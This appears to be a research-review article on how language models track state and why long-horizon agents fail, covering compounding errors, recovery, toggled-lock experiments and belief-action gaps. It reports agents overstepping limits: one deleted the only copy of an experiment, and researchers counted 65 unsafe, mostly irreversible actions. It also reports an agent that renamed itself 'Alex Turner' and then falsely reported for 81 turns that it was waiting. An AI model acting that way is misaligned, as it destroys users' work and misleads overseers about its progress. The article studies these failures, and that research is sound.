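Every line adds one fact to the chain, and Astra's accuracy falls each time. Astra seems to manage about four or five facts when some of them are obscure, and Sol two or three. The tester made up the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. But there were only 24 questions, and a model can sometimes skip a step by association. For example, "Danube" and "capital" might suggest Belgrade without the model working through the cities along the river.

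These chains resemble state tracking less than the hash task does, because each step retrieves a fact from the model's memory, while a box or lock problem requires the model to apply an action described in the prompt. Still, performance on them drops with each further dependent step, even in a model that follows ten references in a prompt without a mistake.

Comparable results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 do not seem to be public.

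### Whether looping explains the jump

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, is one example of a looped transformer. It sends each token's vector through all 22 of its layers, then through the same 22 again. The computation is as deep as in an ordinary 44-layer model and takes about as much compute, but the developer has to store only half as many layers.

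Looping doesn't remove the limit on state tracking. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* explains that a state that depends on the previous one must still be computed at a greater depth, and looping only adds more depth. Running 22 layers twice allows at most 44 updates in a row, and probably far fewer.

OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is looped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused and wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This would be true of either a model that ran its layers twice or one with up to twice as many ordinary layers. Pachocki added that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

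Looping could still help more than the extra depth suggests. Suppose a model stores facts about airports in layer 20 but identifies the city only in layer 60. An ordinary transformer can't use layer 20 to look up the city's airport, because that layer has already run, but a looped one runs it again with the city in its input. This could explain why Astra improved so much on chains of remembered facts. Experiments with smaller models are consistent with this explanation, since running the same layers more times improved multi-step maths but left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged.

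The number of facts rose from two or three to four or five, which is close to a doubling and would fit a model of twice the depth. But Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference in depth between the two tested models is unknown. The time horizon seems to have more than doubled, but it is measured in minutes of human work, which don't correspond to layers.

Better training is a serious alternative explanation. In research that Xu and colleagues cite, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems reached at least 15 steps, while Xu and colleagues' own small transformer, trained on problems of one length, reached three. If the choice of training problems can make that much difference, Astra could have gained several steps without extra layers. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could run the same model with fewer loops, if the model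 uses loops, and check whether performance drops more on chains of facts than on the other tasks.

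## What the failures mean for agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command and reads the result. Its commands and outside events change the world, so it needs to know the current state at every step. If a model sometimes misses the effect of a single action, it seems unlikely to track the state correctly over a hundred actions.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting t steps right in a row is then p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

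Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find H, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long.

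The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to fail whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. In real agents, one mistake makes the next more likely, so long tasks can be harder than the formula predicts. But agents also recover from some mistakes, which makes long tasks easier.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested models on keeping a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and writes the new total. The total is the state and the word is the action. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

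Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were first told to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the sequences went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the experiment shows that earlier errors cause later ones, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. With an entirely correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the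 length of the text can't explain their decline.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing earlier turns from the prompt helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models handle far more steps in one turn. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers without reasoning, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 with it and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These are models from 2025, and addition is an easy case because a model can add numbers in any order. The figures don't show how many steps the same models could follow in a mixed series of toggles and locks.

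Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found a similar pattern in 2,518 runs by agents doing realistic work. For software engineering and computer use, they had a label for every step, based on what the agent knew at the time:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
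| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

After a wrong step, the next one was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. These figures alone don't prove that one mistake causes another, because a hard task can produce a cluster of mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to most research on agents' failures. The experiment with inserted errors is better evidence of causation.

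Repeating a step and taking a majority vote can fix independent errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time. *LEAD* (2026) found that consistent errors on a single step make success on a long puzzle practically impossible, even with voting and even if the model handles every other step well.

### When agents recover

Software-engineering agents solved most tasks despite a first mistake, although they overlooked it in their reasoning in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the recoveries to the environment, where a failing test or an error message reveals the mistake and a passing test confirms the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they got less useful feedback and seldom fixed the problem.

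Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model to show how much recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated by a mistake, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, while a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 0.05 and becomes clean again with probability r. If r is 0, about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If r is 0.25, about 60% do, even though a clean run is just as likely to become contaminated at each step. The probabilities are illustrative, but they show why accuracy per step is a poor guide to success on a long task.

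Agents recover from mistakes much better when something alerts them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. Without an error message to prompt them, agents forgot details they had read early on and left out the last steps of a task. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents noticed 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. Models are also unreliable at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks.

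*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that an agent has fewer ways to recover from a mistake as a run goes on, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone at all.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows how a false belief can persist. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Instead of finding Alex in the company chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex's reply.

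The researchers also examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of these runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused it. A language model labelled the runs. For 88 of them, a human had also labelled the step where the run first went wrong, and the model's choice was within one step of the human's in 59% of those. The researchers report no human check of the model's labels for ignored evidence. The sample also leaves out runs in which an agent used such evidence and succeeded, so these figures don't show how often agents ignore contradictions in general.

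### An agent among toggled locks

The toggle experiments in *Computation, Not Memory*, by Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi, come from a small file-management task for agents, so they are the closest link between research on single updates and how agents behave.

The environment contains three log files and a report. Each file is either in the logs folder or in the archive, and either locked or unlocked. The agent must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. The first message lists which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and reports which file it toggled, but not whether it is now locked.

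The agent can always work out the locks from the prompt, which keeps every message and command. It can also use a turn to check a file. The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before a command or write the command immediately. If the model doesn't reason first, it has to choose a command of a few tokens without writing anything about the locks.

The researchers counted attempts to move or delete a file from the logs folder and measured how many were aimed at a locked file:

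| Before each command | Earlier text kept in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning | Commands and short notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning | Commands, notes and full reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Nearly all the improvement came from reasoning before the current command. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt added little, and its effect on Qwen3-8B's violations was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents that reasoned also completed the whole task more often, so they did not avoid violations by doing nothing. Qwen3-8B completed it in 74% to 76% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without it. Qwen3.5-9B completed it in 53% to 65% with reasoning and 35% without it.

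Reasoning reduced violations at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Checking more often did not make up for the lack of reasoning. Qwen3-8B checked a file about three times per episode without reasoning and about one and a half times with it.

With sixteen turns and seven toggles, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning. Reasoning before each command lowered it to 4.6%, and keeping all the earlier reasoning as well lowered it to 1.7%. Earlier reasoning is therefore more useful in longer episodes, where the agent has more events to combine.

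Qwen3-8B's violations on log files complicate the link to missed toggles. Without reasoning, it committed 112 of them. In 106, the agent tried to move a file whose last written value was "locked" and which nobody had toggled since, so the prompt already contained the right answer. Yet no agent violated a lock before the first toggle, so the toggles may have disrupted Qwen3-8B's use of facts that had not changed. The researchers did not test this explanation.

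### Notes that go out of date

Many agents keep notes so that they don't have to work everything out again. A note records the state at the time of writing, so a later action can make it wrong. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with histories in which the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked. They ran each history with and without an added action that toggled the lock. In half of the histories the toggle locked the file, so the agent should stop trying to move it, and in the other half it unlocked the file.

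For Qwen3-8B with its notes in the prompt, the number of histories in which it moved the file was:

| | No new toggle | New toggle |
|---|---|---|
| Note says "unlocked", toggle locks the file: no reasoning | 36 of 75 | 31 of 75 |
| Note says "unlocked", toggle locks the file: reasoning | 52 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| Note says "locked", toggle unlocks the file: no reasoning | 3 of 75 | 9 of 75 |
| Note says "locked", toggle unlocks the file: reasoning | 0 of 75 | 19 of 75 |

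The paper's measure of *update sensitivity* combines these counts by adding the changes in the right direction and dividing by the number of histories. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 5 fewer unsafe moves and 6 more useful ones, for a score of 11/150, or 0.07. With reasoning, its score was (31 + 19)/150, or 0.33. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 0.11 without reasoning to 0.31 with it.

The Qwen3-8B agent that didn't reason did worse with outdated notes than with no notes. It moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when its history contained both commands and notes, compared with 10 when it contained only commands. But notes helped while they were still correct. In a separate test on 400 decisions without reasoning, keeping them reduced violations from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

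Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved a newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the history contained an earlier toggle of the same file, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 cases, it wrote that the file had been toggled "again" but still reached the wrong conclusion. In a new run, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence reduced these unsafe moves from 26 to 13. So a model can also lose count of toggles in its written reasoning, and part of the difficulty seems to be telling similar events apart.

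### Knowing the state and acting on it

An agent can fail because it has the wrong state, or because it has the right state and chooses the wrong action. Better state tracking can help with the first failure but not the second, since in that case the agent already has the information it should use.

To separate knowing which files are locked from acting on that knowledge, Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command. Both models could then report the locks almost perfectly when asked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B still aimed 32% of its attempts at locked files, compared with 49% without the table and 6% with its own reasoning. It also tried to move files more often with the table, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32 over 400 prompts.

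The content of the reasoning mattered more than its length, since filler of the same length did not help. Another test used pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was originally locked. The file was toggled once in both histories, and the reasoning was swapped between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs. With reasoning written for the history in which the file was unlocked, it did so in 39. In a similar test without toggles, changing only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in the finished reasoning changed the decision to move the file in only one pair. The agent seems to follow the reasoning's conclusion about what to do more than its statement of whether the file is locked.

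Reasoning affected Qwen3.5-9B differently, making it less likely to move a locked file but no more likely to move a newly unlocked one. In 303 pairs with one toggle, its moves of the locked file fell from 98 to 7 with reasoning, while its moves of the unlocked file went from 13 to 12. A test that counts only violations would show the first result but not the second.

Mouseli and Moayedi also looked inside the models for the difference between answering and acting. They used pairs of prompts that differed in whether a file was locked, and patched single directions at the last token. A direction estimated from the choice to move the file reproduced most of the effect of patching the whole vector. Directions estimated from the answer to "Is the file locked?" reproduced at most 2% of the effect on the action.

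This result shows that finding the direction behind the model's answer does not necessarily give a researcher a way to control, or even predict, its action. The action may still depend on the lock. At the last token, the model is about to produce either a lock word or a command, and the directions for two different outputs may have little in common even if both depend on the same fact.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in a task that requires no memory. The model gpt-oss-20b moves through a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. Before every move, it sees the whole current grid and whether it has the key. It doesn't have to update an old state, so a bad move can't come from failing to account for an earlier action.

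Trained probes estimate the model's beliefs about where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. How much the model values each resulting position is estimated from its past choices. The *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from the estimated beliefs. If the best move is worth 2.0 and the chosen move is worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

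Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between beliefs and actions fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, and it fell by a similar proportion on decisions where every probe was correct. Meanwhile, the probes became worse at identifying the model's position. Their accuracy on the exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on states they had not seen in training. A clearer estimate of the state therefore doesn't seem to explain why beliefs and actions matched better after reasoning.

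These measurements depend on a weak estimate of what the model values. With four possible moves, the estimated values predicted the actual move only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, so some of the gap may be error in the estimate. The researchers also fitted separate values for the two stages, so the fall in the gap may partly reflect a better fit after reasoning.

The model's answers to questions about the current state provide more direct evidence. In three examples, its answers correctly stated that a wall blocked its chosen move, but it still attempted that move. In the sample that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model's preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but its answers about the current state switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. Changing the reasoning text also had far more effect than editing activations. A single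 sentence recommending the second-best move switched the model's choice in at least 62.5% of cases at every level of confidence. Adding an activation direction associated with a target move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction.

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests whether actions depend on the right fact, without trying to identify beliefs. Each prompt contains a decisive fact, such as a reason to choose option A or a rule that forbids an action, and the model chooses one of six actions. Changing the decisive fact should change the action, while an irrelevant change should not. The scoring program specifies in advance which action should follow each change, and the prompt doesn't label the correct action.

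With the full prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time. When Jia removed the decisive fact and kept the rest of the context, accuracy fell to 3.7%. Less thorough removals lowered accuracy by an average of only about four percentage points across four models. But in a related test, the decisive field contained the code for the correct action, so the models could have copied it. High accuracy in such a test is therefore not evidence that a model can combine an old state with an action.

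When the prompt for one event contained the decisive field from another, GPT-5.4-mini followed the misplaced field in 95.8% of cases and Qwen3-max in 53.3%. A simple check that the field belonged to the current event reduced both figures to 3.3%. An agent could use a similar check to reject a note about a file if someone had toggled the file since the agent wrote the note.

Jia also applied the measure to 300 real software issues, where six models had to identify the files that needed changes. Adding the measure to predictors such as confidence and search scores improved predictions of success from 0.873 to 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the measure is useful beyond artificial choices, although finding the right files is only the first step in fixing an issue.

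### From single-pass failures to unreliable agents

The results on toggled locks give some support to the idea that models that fail in a single pass make unreliable agents. When Qwen3-8B had to act immediately, it often followed the last written value instead of the current one, and its violations were more frequent in longer episodes. Agents that skip reasoning to save time or money face the same problem. The removal failures on the box task suggest that an agent that deletes a file from one folder might wrongly treat a file of the same name in another folder as deleted.

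But most of Qwen3-8B's violations involved locks that had not changed since their last written value, so better state tracking alone would not have prevented them. The experiments used models of 8, 9 and 20 billion parameters, and Qwen3-14B gained only about half as much from reasoning as Qwen3-8B did. Nobody seems to have published the same tests on the strongest models of late 2026.

The inference is weaker still if the agent writes out its reasoning before each action, because the whole calculation no longer has to fit in a single pass. The agent can still make mistakes in that reasoning, as Qwen3-8B did when it miscounted the toggles.

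An agent can also avoid the calculation by checking the file. This replaces an uncertain memory with an observation, provided that the file doesn't change again before the agent acts. Checks take time, and they only help if the agent uses the result. But a model that can't track ten toggles could still manage a file system safely if it always checked a lock just before moving a file.

Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and such tasks can require hundreds of steps. An agent would need an accuracy of about 99.86% per step to complete 500 steps without a mistake half of the time. With the 3% error rate that Rahman and colleagues found after correct steps, its chance of doing so would be less than one in a million. The strongest models probably make fewer mistakes than the agents in that study, but their success on long tasks must also depend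 heavily on recovering from their mistakes.

A coding agent can recover from mistakes more easily than most agents, because it can run tests and undo most changes. Single-pass failures are more worrying where an agent acts without reasoning, gets no error message and can't reverse the result. For example, an agent that sends a payment based on an outdated account balance may learn of the mistake only after the money has gone.

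### Testing an agent's use of state

A good test makes the current state differ from the last written one and then sees what the agent does. Here is a possible sequence for one unlocked file, in which the agent should move the file whenever it is unlocked but handles other work first:

| Event | Lock now | Agent's last note | May the agent move the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening message lists the file as unlocked | unlocked | none | yes |
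| The agent notes that the file is unlocked | unlocked | correct | yes |
| Someone toggles the file | locked | outdated | no |
| Someone toggles a different file | locked | outdated | no |
| Someone toggles the first file again | unlocked | correct again | yes |

An agent that relies on its note gets three of the five rows right. An agent that avoids any file after a toggle gets four right, and only the last row shows that it isn't tracking the lock. Violations and failures to move a file when allowed need separate scores, because an agent that never moves anything has no violations.

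After every event, the tester should let the agent choose a command and, in a separate copy of the episode, ask it for the state. If the answer stayed in the agent's history, it would give the agent a new written record of the state. If both the answer and the command are wrong, the agent has probably lost track of the lock. If only the command is wrong, the agent has the information but doesn't act on it. If only the answer is wrong, the correct command may be luck, or the agent may use different information for the answer and the command.

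The tester should run the same sequence with and without reasoning, and with and without the agent's earlier notes. Longer versions should toggle the same file several times, since Qwen3-8B seemed to have trouble telling repeated announcements apart. The tester should also insert an earlier mistake into some versions. Accuracy after a correct step and accuracy after a wrong one should be reported separately rather than averaged, because the difference shows how well the agent recovers.

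A short program can replay the events and determine the state of every lock exactly, so the tester doesn't need to rely on another model, which could easily misjudge the run. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, even the best succeeded in fewer than a third of software-engineering and computer-use runs.

An agent's score should cover its actions along the way as well as the final result. In one run that counted as solved, an agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across their runs, and three quarters of those actions were irreversible.
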